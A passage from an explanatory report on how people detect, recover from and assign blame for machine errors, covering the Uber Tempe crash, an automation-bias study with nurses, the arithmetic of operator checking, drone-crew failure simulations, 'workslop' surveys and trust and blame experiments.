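| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; software suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Car travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

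The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber could have anticipated this limitation, because its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and its training prepared them for this.

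Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. If the hazard remained, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The design thus left the most urgent cases to the operator, much as Bainbridge had warned, and gave her almost no notice. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

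The operator had shown that she could respond to a timely alert. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. To avoid the pedestrian, she would have had to notice the danger herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

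The operator was not paying attention. Her phone was streaming a television show for the entire trip, against company rules, and she looked down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

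The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That diagnosis is plausible, though one crash cannot prove it, since someone may watch television at work for reasons unrelated to the machine's reliability. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her many chances to learn that looking away usually had no consequences. The problem was evidently not limited to her, as Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though its managers rarely checked the video.

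The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log unusual events. The remaining operator did both jobs, with no colleague to notice that she was looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car's standard system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20.

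Uber later restored the second operator and Volvo's safety systems, and installed a camera that triggers an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes address errors that an operator misses because she isn't looking.

### Missing an error in plain sight

Operators also miss errors when they are looking at the evidence. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than it deserves relative to other information. Unlike a complacent nurse, who doesn't look at the patient's chart, a nurse with automation bias may read it carefully and still accept the machine's wrong recommendation.

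Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment on this question in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. They had reported it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as "Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings". In a simulated remote-monitoring task, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern for the patients in ten historical intensive-care cases, on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ratings to the others.

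The display always included the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked under four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a percentage showing the AI's prediction that the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, without a prediction
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's account of the study, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), gives a slightly smaller gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had similar but weaker benefits and harms.

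In the nursing study, participants working alone easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with, but they got those cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction. Knowledge of the task had protected Stall Catchers players from some of the assistant's errors, but the nursing result suggests that such knowledge is not reliable protection. The display may explain part of the difference, since the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that, in Rayo's view, overwhelmed everything else.

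Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patients. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling operators to try harder would not help much.

The percentages come from concern ratings in an exercise, and most participants were undergraduates. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The figures are also for the extremes of the AI's performance. Whether such a tool would help a hospital overall depends on how often its predictions mislead staff and how serious the consequences are.

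In the team's method, Joint Activity Testing, testers measure how people perform with the AI on a range of difficult cases, including ones the AI handles well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each separately. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) makes this a minimum requirement for deploying AI where mistakes can kill people. The case for this requirement is strong, because testing the AI alone would have missed the main finding, that participants lost an ability when they used the AI.

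### The arithmetic of checking

Putting a person in charge of checking a machine can increase the total number of errors. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the operator detects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. If the operator corrects every error she detects, and every override of a correct output produces an error, the remaining error rate is:

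e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If a machine errs in 5% of cases (e = 5%), it gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. An operator who catches 60% of those errors (d = 60%) corrects 30 and misses 20. If she also overrides 4% of the 950 correct outputs (f = 4%), she adds 38 errors. The total is then 58, compared with 50 if nobody had checked. Halving f to 2% cuts the added errors to 19 and the total to 39.

| Machine error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | False-override rate (f) | Errors left in 1,000 cases | Errors with no operator |
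|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 58 | 50 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 39 | 50 |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 48 | 50 |
| 1% | 60% | 4% | 44 | 10 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.5% | 9 | 10 |

At a 5% error rate, halving the false overrides removes 19 errors, while halving the missed errors, by raising detection from 60% to 80%, removes only ten. The machine is right so often that even a small rate of false overrides affects many cases. The operator reduces the total only if:

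f < ed ÷ (1 − e)

If the operator detects 60% of errors, that limit is about 3.2% when the machine errs in 5% of cases and about 0.6% when it errs in 1%. The operator of a more accurate machine therefore has to be much more careful about overruling it. In practice, d and f tend to rise together, because a more suspicious operator rejects more outputs, both correct and incorrect. Uber faced the same trade-off when its software delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

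The formula also shows that a more accurate machine can leave fewer uncaught errors even if the operator becomes worse at noticing them, as the automation conundrum predicts. Suppose the operator never overrides a correct output. With a 5% error rate and 60% detection, 20 errors remain in 1,000 cases. If the machine's error rate falls to 1% and the operator stops noticing errors altogether, 10 remain. The improvement is still worth having unless the remaining errors are much more harmful than the old ones.

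Errors usually differ in how much harm they do. In the first row of the table, the operator removes 30 machine errors and adds 38 of her own, so she still reduces the total harm if the average error she removes does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as the average error she adds. This would often be true if the machine's errors were missed emergencies and hers were unnecessary visits to a patient's bedside. A false override may also only waste time, as in the Marvin game, where workers who ignored a correct recommendation could always compute the right answer themselves.

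Nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* described generative AI tools that invented medical citations or gave inaccurate drug information, and clinical systems that frequently raised false alarms. They had to cross-check the output of both, which added to their fatigue and used up some of the time the AI had saved.

Checking fewer cases can reduce both the workload and the false overrides if the operator knows where the machine tends to fail. Suppose 40 of the 50 machine errors fall among 200 cases of a recognisable kind, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 800. An operator who checks only the 200, with the original 60% detection and 4% false overrides, misses 16 errors there and adds about six. Including the ten errors among the cases she doesn't check, about 32 remain, compared with 58 when she checks everything, and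 she does only a fifth of the checking. Some interfaces prompt operators to check such cases, but someone must first identify them.

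## How does a team keep working after the machine has failed?

Once someone has noticed a machine error, the team still has to finish the task. Much of the evidence on how teams do this comes from the simulated drone crew of navigator, photographer and AI pilot. In several experiments with this crew, researchers at Arizona State University and partner institutions caused failures on purpose and recorded whether the crew still got its photographs.

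### The drone-crew simulation

Each mission lasts 40 minutes and usually has 11 to 13 targets on the ground. Each crew member sees only some of the information, so they have to exchange messages for every photograph, in three steps:

1. **Information.** The navigator tells the pilot where the next target is and what limits on airspeed and altitude apply there.
2. **Negotiation.** The pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera settings and stay within those limits.
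3. **Feedback.** The photographer takes the picture, judges whether it is good enough, and tells the others to move on or try again.

The researchers score each target by how long the aircraft spends within range of it:

target score = 1,000 − seconds within range − 200 if the crew misses the photograph

A crew that gets a good picture after 90 seconds scores 910.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, describe three experiments, each with a different kind of pilot. In one, the pilot was an ordinary participant, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was an AI. In another, some crews flew with a real program built on ACT-R, a software model of human thinking. In the third, a trained experimenter in another room imitated that program and failed at scheduled times. The experimenter could produce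 the same failure at the same target for every crew, which a real program would not do consistently.

Most of the findings on recovery come from the experiment with scheduled failures, which Lematta (2019) describes in the master's thesis *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*. Twenty-two crews flew ten missions over two sessions held one to two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. Each later mission had two, and the tenth also had a hijacking.

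Lematta reproduces the written guides that described the pilot's limitations to participants. The navigator was supposed to give each waypoint's name, type, limits and radius in full sentences, because abbreviations might confuse the pilot. All of this had to go into one message so that a message from the photographer couldn't arrive in the middle. For example, the navigator might announce the next waypoint, the photographer might ask for more altitude at the current one, and the navigator might then add that there are no restrictions. The pilot may apply the photographer's request to the next waypoint and be confused by the navigator's last message.

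A current language model would probably interpret the abbreviations correctly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond when a machine misinterprets input than of how often modern machines do so.

### Failures and remedies

Johnson and colleagues used eight failures in a shorter experiment with 30 crews and five missions. To overcome a failure, a crew had to find the remedy and take a good photograph within a time limit:

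| Failure | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot keeps asking for information it has already received | Keep sending accurate information until it understands | 7 min |
| Pilot applies the wrong airspeed and altitude | Keep sending the correct settings until it understands | 7 min |
| Hijacked pilot flies to an enemy waypoint but reports the correct one | Alert "Intel", an outside message channel, and return to course | 10 min |
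| Photographer's screen loses flight data | Send the data from someone else's workstation | 7 min |
| Pilot's screen loses flight data | Send the data from someone else's workstation | 7 min |
| Photographer cannot send messages to the pilot | Send them through the navigator | 7 min |
| All six of the crew's screens go dark in turn, then come back | Recognise that everyone is affected and agree on target settings early | 5.5 min |
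| Pilot loses altitude and airspeed data and leaves before the photographer gets a good picture | Supply the data and correct the pilot | 7 min |

A crew normally has a little over three minutes per target, so a failure that lasts seven minutes takes up the time for two.

Most of these remedies are forms of persisting, relaying, rerouting or escalating. A fifth type of remedy, taking over, does not appear in the simulation but is common elsewhere.

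*Persisting* means giving the machine the correct information again until it acts on it. This works in the simulation because the pilot is scripted to understand eventually. An operator at work has no such guarantee and must decide when to stop, which can be hard. If the aircraft stays within range, a crew that gives up after one minute gets a target score of 740, while a crew that gets the photograph after six minutes scores 640. Persisting for more than 200 extra seconds loses more points than missing the photograph. Yet the researchers also count failures overcome, and a crew gets full credit on that measure at any time within the limit. How long to persist therefore depends on how much the result is worth, which the operator needs to know beforehand.

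*Relaying* means supplying information that a teammate's display no longer shows. If the pilot loses its altitude and airspeed readings, the photographer, whose screen shows the same figures, can read them out. Relaying depends on this overlap, so a designer who removes every duplicate reading to tidy up the screens leaves the crew without a way to replace a lost one.

*Rerouting* means sending a message by another path. When the photographer's link to the pilot fails, the photographer gets an error message at each attempt to send a message and can ask the navigator to pass the request on. The navigator then has to handle extra messages while planning the route, and each negotiation takes longer.

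*Taking over* means that a person does the machine's part of the task. Neither human in the drone crew can fly the aircraft, so the experiments can't show when crews should take over or how well they would do it. The air traffic control experiment and the research on skill loss suggest that taking over is difficult, especially for people who have relied on the machine for a long time.

*Escalating* means alerting someone outside the team. It is the remedy for the hijacking because the pilot's messages are false, so the crew can't solve the problem by talking to the pilot. A crew member has to compare the pilot's reports with the aircraft's actual course, and trust the course over the reports.

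The same symptom can require different responses. If an aircraft is heading to the wrong place, its pilot may be confused and need the correct waypoint again, or may be hijacked and accept the correction but ignore it. Resending the waypoint takes little effort and is worth trying first. If the pilot confirms it but the aircraft doesn't turn, the crew should escalate, because further corrections only give the hijacked aircraft more time to reach the enemy waypoint.

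### What successful crews did differently

Demir, McNeese and colleagues found that crews recovered better from equipment failures than from failures of the pilot's understanding (*An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams Operating Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, 2019). They think this was because equipment failures were more obvious, crews took longer to identify the pilot's strange behaviour, and people let the pilot's failures continue because they trusted it too much and themselves too little.

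The study doesn't separate these explanations, though the first two seem enough to produce a difference. A photographer whose flight data vanish knows at once that something is wrong, but if the aircraft climbs too high, she may wonder whether the navigator asked for it. The two kinds of failure also differed in difficulty and time limits, so the result may depend partly on which failures the researchers chose.

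To design their training, Johnson and colleagues compared the three most effective and three least effective crews from an earlier experiment. Crews overcame equipment failures by sharing information between workstations in time to complete the photograph, and overcame the pilot's failures by persisting. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that persisting requires calibrated trust, because the crew must recognise that the pilot is wrong without giving up on it. Six crews are too few to establish this, but the distinction is useful because a crew that is good at passing on data may still give up too early on a pilot that is wrong.

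The researchers also coded the messages in the 22-crew experiment as "pushing" (offering information before anyone asks) or "pulling" (asking for it). During normal flight, the best and worst crews pushed at similar rates, about 1.2 and 0.9 messages a minute. During equipment failures, the best crews pushed 1.6 a minute and the worst 1.4. When the pilot itself failed, the rates were 2.0 and 1.5. The worst crews pushed more when something went wrong, but hardly more for pilot failures than for equipment failures, even though pilot failures were harder to diagnose.

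When the pilot failed, the best crews both asked more questions and offered more information. The researchers had expected good crews to ask fewer questions as they offered more information, a pattern known from all-human teams. The best crews' rate of requests for information doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 messages a minute, while the weakest crews' rate rose from 0.9 to 1.4. Groups of crews did not differ in the total number of messages they sent, so they differed in the kinds of messages.

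These figures need careful interpretation because the coding included the pilot's messages. A pilot that keeps asking the same question raises the crew's pulling rate by itself. The researchers also sorted the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and nearly every remedy involved sending information, so we would expect crews that overcame more failures to have sent more of it. The experiment can't show whether pushing more information would turn a weak crew into a strong one.

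Of two crews compared in the final mission, one overcame an equipment failure, a failure of the pilot and the hijacking, and all of its members wrote more often during each. The other overcame only the equipment failure. According to Demir and colleagues, its navigator took no part during the pilot failure, and during the hijacking its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or did not notice the attack. Each person can end up waiting for the other to deal with a misbehaving pilot, but when a display is lost, whoever needs its data has to speak up.

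Lematta looked at whether good crews experimented more. He counted messages outside the usual photograph routine that were new in content, sender or recipient, such as the first time the navigator copied the photographer in on a waypoint's limits. After he had excluded three crews, the numbers per mission were:

| Group | New messages per mission | Failures overcome per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Best crews (5) | 46 | 1.8 |
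| Middle crews (7) | 22 | 1.4 |
| Weakest crews (7) | 36 | 1.1 |

The best crews tried significantly more new messages than the middle crews, but not significantly more than the weakest. Lematta used a looser statistical threshold than usual because he had few crews. He suggests that the weakest crews may have experimented at bad moments or with irrelevant content, for example sending details of ordinary waypoints while the aircraft was over a target. If he is right, encouraging people to try something when a machine fails won't help unless they also know what the task needs at that moment.

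New messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth as crews settled into a routine. They rose to 45 in the tenth, when the hijacking gave crews a problem they had not seen before. Crews seem to have remembered the solutions they found and reused them when a failure recurred, which fits the way operators learn an error boundary. A new failure still requires people to work out a solution together.

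### How the pilot's habits spread

Recovery depends on people volunteering information, but an AI pilot that volunteers little can lead its crewmates to do the same. The ACT-R pilot could request what it needed, but it lacked information about what the navigator and photographer needed and when. Crews with this pilot offered less information than all-human crews and relied more on asking for it. Demir and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that one member's timing and style of communication gradually shape everyone else's.

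The effect also worked in the other direction. Crews performed best when an experimenter flew as an expert pilot who asked for and passed on information at the right moments. Johnson and colleagues later built a form of training on this. Lematta compares the finding with a 2016 experiment by Chiou and Lee, in which participants ran a simulated hospital schedule alongside a computer agent and shared fewer resources when the agent cooperated less.

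Johnson and colleagues suspect that the harm came from the ACT-R pilot's limited communication rather than from its being a machine. But in the experiment where every pilot was an ordinary human participant, crews who believed their pilot was an AI liked it more and gave it more suggestions than crews who knew it was human, yet planned less together and handled targets less efficiently. The belief alone seems to have changed how people behaved, which complicates that explanation.

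Effort may also have played a part, since people who have to write full, unambiguous sentences to a pilot will probably send fewer optional messages. Participants in the 22-crew experiment were also told to avoid sending unnecessary information because one teammate was an AI. This instruction protects the pilot from confusion, but it could also discourage the extra messages that help a crew notice and survive a failure.

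A pilot that communicates little may do little harm in routine missions. Lematta reports that crews with the ACT-R pilot did not perform significantly differently from inexperienced all-human crews. The habit of sharing little information matters more when a display fails, because a photographer who has stopped updating the navigator may not think to resume when the navigator needs the information.

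### How fast a team reorganises

Researchers have also tried to measure recovery from the pattern of a team's activity, without reading the messages. One approach measures how repetitive the communication is. For each minute of a mission, Demir and colleagues recorded whether each crew member had sent a message. They then looked for moments when the crew returned to an earlier state, and calculated:

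determinism = repeated moments that form longer sequences ÷ all repeated moments

Scores range from 0%, when the crew never repeats a sequence, to 100%, when it repeats one perfectly. In example missions, a crew with an inexperienced human pilot scored 34%, one with the expert pilot 47%, and one with the ACT-R pilot 52%. Since the expert's crews performed best, Demir and colleagues conclude that teams do well when they are neither too rigid nor too unstable. However, the expert pilot also asked better questions, so a moderate score may result from good teamwork rather than cause it.

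The measure is harder to interpret during failures. In the final mission, the crew that overcame all three failures scored 48%, and the crew that overcame only one scored 54%. Demir and colleagues describe the better crew as more rigid, but by their own figures it was less rigid. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), which also compared one strong and one weak crew, found the strong one more flexible. A six-point gap between two crews is too little evidence to show whether stronger crews are more rigid or more flexible.

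Another approach measures how quickly activity changes after a failure. It uses entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable a series of states is. In its standard form:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of time spent in each state, and the sum runs over all states. H is 0 if a crew spends a whole minute on one kind of activity and 2 if it divides the minute equally among four kinds. When a failure disrupts the routine, people write to different teammates and use different controls, and the entropy rises. Researchers can time how long the team takes to begin changing, to reach the peak of the change, and to settle down again, which they call relaxation time.

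Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, applied measures of this kind to the aircraft, its controls, the crew's messages and the system as a whole in two of the drone-crew experiments. Crews reorganised more during failures than during routine flight. The timing of this change was consistently related to target scores, but less strongly and consistently to mission scores and the number of failures overcome.

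Grimm's (2020) earlier thesis on both experiments, *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, gives the direction of these relations. Crews that reached their peak of reorganisation sooner tended to have higher target scores, but lower scores on a separate measure of how they performed during and after a failure. The results don't support Grimm's expectation that faster reorganisation would go with better performance on every measure. He also found that effective crews reorganised less markedly during failures. A good crew may need only a small change, such as one person reading out a number, while a struggling crew changes everything at once.

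Planted failures are easy to time because their start and remedy are known, but they are unlike most failures at work. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, published in 2019, applied the method to four unplanned failures of the pilot. In 2025, *Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies* reported two engineering tests in simulated space missions, where the more resilient team had shorter relaxation times. A measure of how strongly team members influenced each other was also more sensitive than a count of their messages.

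If these methods prove reliable, a supervisor could use them to see that a team is struggling before it shows in the results. So far they can detect that a team has changed its behaviour, but not whether the change was the right one. For example, a crew that mistakenly responds to the hijacking by urgently resending waypoints to the pilot has also changed its behaviour.

### When workarounds hide defects

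One objection to praising this skill is that a good workaround can hide the defect that made it necessary. When a drone crew still delivers its photograph, the people who receive it see no problem, and the designer has no reason to fix the pilot. In the drone-crew experiments, only the remedy for the hijacking involves telling anyone outside the team, so a crew could overcome every other failure in the table without its managers learning that anything had gone wrong.

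Suppose the pilot misreads the altitude at 80 of 1,000 targets. An experienced crew recovers from 72 of these errors and misses eight photographs. A new crew recovers from 40 and misses 40. Managers who count photographs will conclude that the new crew is five times worse and send it for training, although both crews have the same faulty pilot. They will also overlook the time the experienced crew spends on its 72 recoveries, which is almost five hours at four minutes each.

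The simulation has a similar gap between its measures. Lematta's middle crews overcame failures and handled targets about as well as the best crews, with no significant difference on either measure. But their average mission score was 303, compared with 381 for the best crews and 275 for the weakest. The mission score also deducts points for time spent in warning and alarm states. Lematta concludes that the middle crews gave up more of their overall mission performance to keep up their results at individual targets.

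Preventive workarounds are even harder to see. Once the photographer has persuaded the navigator to mention only one target per message, the pilot no longer receives the two-target messages it misreads. The logs then show no pilot errors, and the only sign of the limitation is a habit that two people share. If one of them leaves, the replacement may trigger the error on the first day.

This doesn't justify forbidding workarounds. A crew that let the pilot fail in order to expose a defect would lose photographs, and in other jobs people could be hurt. The usual recommendation is that teams log and report workarounds. A useful entry would record what the machine did, how the team responded, how long that took and whether the problem had occurred before. The log would include precautions as well as rescues.

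Software can find many workarounds by automatically recording delays, repeated messages and manual corrections, so an organisation doesn't have to rely on busy people to report them. For example, the target score drops by a point for every second within range, so a three-minute rescue lowers the score by 180 points even if the photograph is perfect. These records would still miss the navigator's habit of mentioning one target at a time, which causes no delay and which only the people who adopted it can explain.

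Uber's test cars show how a known limitation can persist in a real workplace. Before the Tempe crash, the company trained its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not make the software allow for them. This supports part of the objection, because the company relied on people to cover for a defect. But the operators had not hidden the defect, since their trainers already knew about the situation. A report would have helped only if it had reached someone with the authority to change the software or keep the car off the road until the software could handle such pedestrians.

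Logging also takes attention away from the machine, so an operator recording one failure can miss another. Uber's lone operators had to both watch the road and keep the log. Teams that need to report workarounds should have time to do it after the task, or a second person to do it.

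## How do machine errors strain relations among the people on a team?

The person who spends time recovering from a machine error is often not the one who triggered it. For example, when the drone crew's AI pilot misreads the navigator's message about two targets, the photographer has to correct the altitude. The photographer may resent the extra work and blame the navigator, who may answer that the pilot misread the message. They may then disagree about whether the pilot should set altitudes at all. If they write to each other less after the argument, the crew will be slower to notice the next failure.

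Some research supports each step of that quarrel, but much of it comes from offices and simple games, and participants in several of the experiments had no human teammates.

### Extra work for a colleague

The best-known evidence concerns "workslop", which is AI-generated work that looks polished but is unhelpful, poor or wrong. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the term in September 2025 and surveyed full-time US desk workers about it. The sender of workslop is usually an operator who has passed on a machine's errors without catching them or warning the recipient. (Sometimes the machine did exactly what the sender asked, and the request was the problem.)

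According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that dealing with each instance took an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work personally. If both estimates are right, the two people together lose about 20 minutes even when the sender spends no time on the work.

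Recipients also thought less of the sender. About half saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% as less trustworthy. Nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again. Yet 53% of respondents admitted that some of the work they had sent to others might be workslop, so many of the critical recipients had probably sent it too.

BetterUp reports a sample of 1,004 people in its text and 1,150 in its infographic. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* also reports 1,150, with 41% receiving workslop and 1 hour and 56 minutes per incident, so the results hardly depend on which count is right.

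The reliance on self-reported data is a more serious limitation. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and estimated the lost time themselves. The definition also covers only bad work, and BetterUp reports no comparison with equally bad work produced without AI. The survey therefore can't show how much of the lost respect was due to AI and how much to the poor work.

The cost estimate is confusing as well. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 × 12 × 10,000 is about $22 million. The smaller total is correct only if the $186 applies just to the 41% of workers who receive workslop.

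BetterUp has a commercial interest in these results. Its article ends by promoting the company's platform, which is easier to sell if the problem looks large. It is somewhat reassuring that a university laboratory was involved, but that doesn't make the respondents' estimates more accurate.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure from a survey of US desk workers, in which 38% reported receiving workslop and estimated spending 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. The paper's own research took place at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and so has the opposite interest to BetterUp's. Using 22 interviews and a survey of 1,534 employees, the researchers listed what co-workers expect of each other when they prepare, share and take responsibility for AI-supported work. The list doesn't measure how often people break these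 expectations or how much trust they lose when they do.

### Why colleagues disagree about using the machine again

Choudhuri and colleagues connect the problem to an older finding that workplace software can benefit one person by creating work for another who doesn't share the benefit. Two sensible people can then disagree about whether to keep a machine, even if they agree on how often it fails.

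Suppose an analyst uses a language model to draft reports for a colleague. The model saves the analyst s minutes per report. A share e of the reports contain errors that the analyst misses, and each of these costs the colleague c minutes. Their combined saving per report is:

s − e × c

If the model saves 30 minutes per report and a faulty report costs 110 minutes, close to the survey's estimate, the results for ten reports are:

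| Reports with missed errors | Analyst saves | Colleague loses | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300 min | 110 min | 190 min saved |
| 2 in 10 | 300 min | 220 min | 80 min saved |
| 3 in 10 | 300 min | 330 min | 30 min lost |

When one report in ten is faulty, the analyst is right that the model saves the team time, even though it also makes the colleague's day longer, as she says. The team stops saving time once about 27% of reports are faulty (30 ÷ 110), but the analyst's own day doesn't change at that point.

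They may also disagree about the facts. If the colleague fixes the faulty reports without saying so, the analyst sees ten successes out of ten and may think the colleague is exaggerating the problem. Each may then persuade other people, since opinions of a machine spread through a team.

One remedy is for the colleague to send faulty reports back. The analyst then learns how often the model fails and bears more of the burden, which gives him a reason to check reports or stop using the model roughly when the team would want him to. But the colleague still has to find the error and tell him. That is harder when the sender is her boss, and in BetterUp's survey 16% of workslop went from leaders to their teams.

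### Who loses trust after an error

Quarrels over extra work become more serious when people start to trust each other less. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how an error affects trust in a human expert, in an AI assistant and in the two as a team. In their experiment, the human made the errors and the AI corrected them, the reverse of operator mediation.

The researchers showed 166 online participants a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none. In one version he worked without AI and checked his scans against a reference book. In another he asked an AI to check them, and in a third the AI monitored him automatically. The AI was always right, and every scan ended successfully.

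Kim and colleagues combined these results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. Although the AI's corrections had saved the outcome, participants who saw the expert make errors gave him an average trust rating of 68 out of 100, compared with 79 from those who saw none. They also rated his expertise, integrity and goodwill lower and were less willing to use him again.

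Among the 219 participants who saw a version with AI, the expert's errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the human-AI team. However, the researchers did not test whether the errors affected trust in the human and trust in the AI differently. One effect can be significant and the other not, even when the two don't reliably differ, so the study doesn't establish that errors reduce trust in the human more than trust in the AI.

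In the medical study, average trust ratings for the AI were slightly higher when it had caught errors than when there were none to catch. This makes sense, because an assistant that corrects a mistake has proved useful.

The study is good evidence that people rate an expert lower after a visible mistake, even when no harm follows. It is much weaker evidence on whether a machine's failure lowers trust in the person who operates it, because the AI never failed. If people lose trust only in whoever made the error, the drone crew should trust the AI pilot less after a wrong altitude and go on trusting each other. The workslop survey suggests a different outcome when the machine's work arrives under a person's name, because the recipient sees the sender and may only suspect that a machine was involved. Whether teammates can see who did what may therefore matter a great deal, though neither study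 tested this. Kim's participants were also strangers who watched one short simulation, whereas colleagues have months of other evidence about each other.

In the medical study, participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 on a seven-point scale when the AI monitored him automatically, 5.0 when he asked for its help and 4.6 when he worked without it. The difference between the last two ratings could be due to chance, so asking for help did not clearly damage his reputation. A few participants said that asking the AI suggested uncertainty or inexperience, while others thought it showed care. The advising study showed no such pattern. Patients, at least, may therefore give less credit to an operator who checks openly with a machine than to one whose checks happen in the background.

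### How rank and human likeness shift blame

How much people blame the machine may also depend on its appearance and rank. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, tested this with 31 participants in a simple air traffic game. Players guided aircraft past a danger zone while an AI partner suggested routes. Each of the six partners had either a human-like face and a voice or a silent, machine-like picture. Each also wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, while the player always had two. All six partners had the same error rates.

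After each of 24 rounds, players rated on a seven-point scale how much their partner was to blame for the team's errors. They blamed three-star human-like partners 0.62 points more than one-star human-like partners, and the gap grew to 0.92 in hard rounds. When Gall and Stanton averaged over all rounds, human likeness made no significant difference at any rank. In hard rounds only, players blamed the one-star human-like partner 0.73 points less than the one-star machine-like partner.

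These results need caution, partly because it is unclear what the stars meant to most players. To check that the stars had worked as a sign of rank, the researchers asked players whether each partner was a leader or a follower. The average answers were nearly the same for all six partners, although some players wrote that they had expected more from a three-star partner. Gall and Stanton also say that players accepted more blame themselves when their partner was human-like and of low rank, but the blame questions covered only the partner. Players who blamed their partner less may have blamed bad luck rather than themselves.

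Round difficulty had a much clearer effect. Players blamed their partners more in hard rounds, although the partners' error rates were the same as in easy ones. Hard rounds had up to eight aircraft instead of four, so there were more chances for bad advice, but players may also have blamed their partners for the difficulty of the task itself. If teams judge human operators in the same way, whoever uses the machine on the hardest cases will get the most blame for its errors.

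Gall and Stanton try to explain why earlier studies disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, participants blamed a self-driving car less than a human driver for an accident, but they blamed the car's manufacturer or software developer, and the government, more than the human driver. People seem to look for a person or an organisation to blame instead of the machine. In an office or a hospital, they may blame the colleague who relied on the machine, because that colleague is nearby and the manufacturer is not.

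People may also apply different moral standards to a person and a machine that make the same choice. In another study that Gall and Stanton describe, participants judged a decision about a military strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. They blamed a human drone pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The explanation offered in the study is that people are less inclined to see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command. An operator who passes on a machine's decision could therefore face criticism that nobody would direct at the machine.

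### How a failing machine changes people's own conduct

A machine that fails can also make the people around it less cooperative. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which they moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. One player could carry a light box at normal speed or a medium box thirty times more slowly, but heavy boxes needed both the human and the robot.

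Everyone played two games. For half the participants, the robot worked properly in both. For the other half, it failed in the second game by breaking eight boxes, delivering four to the wrong place and fetching three out of order.

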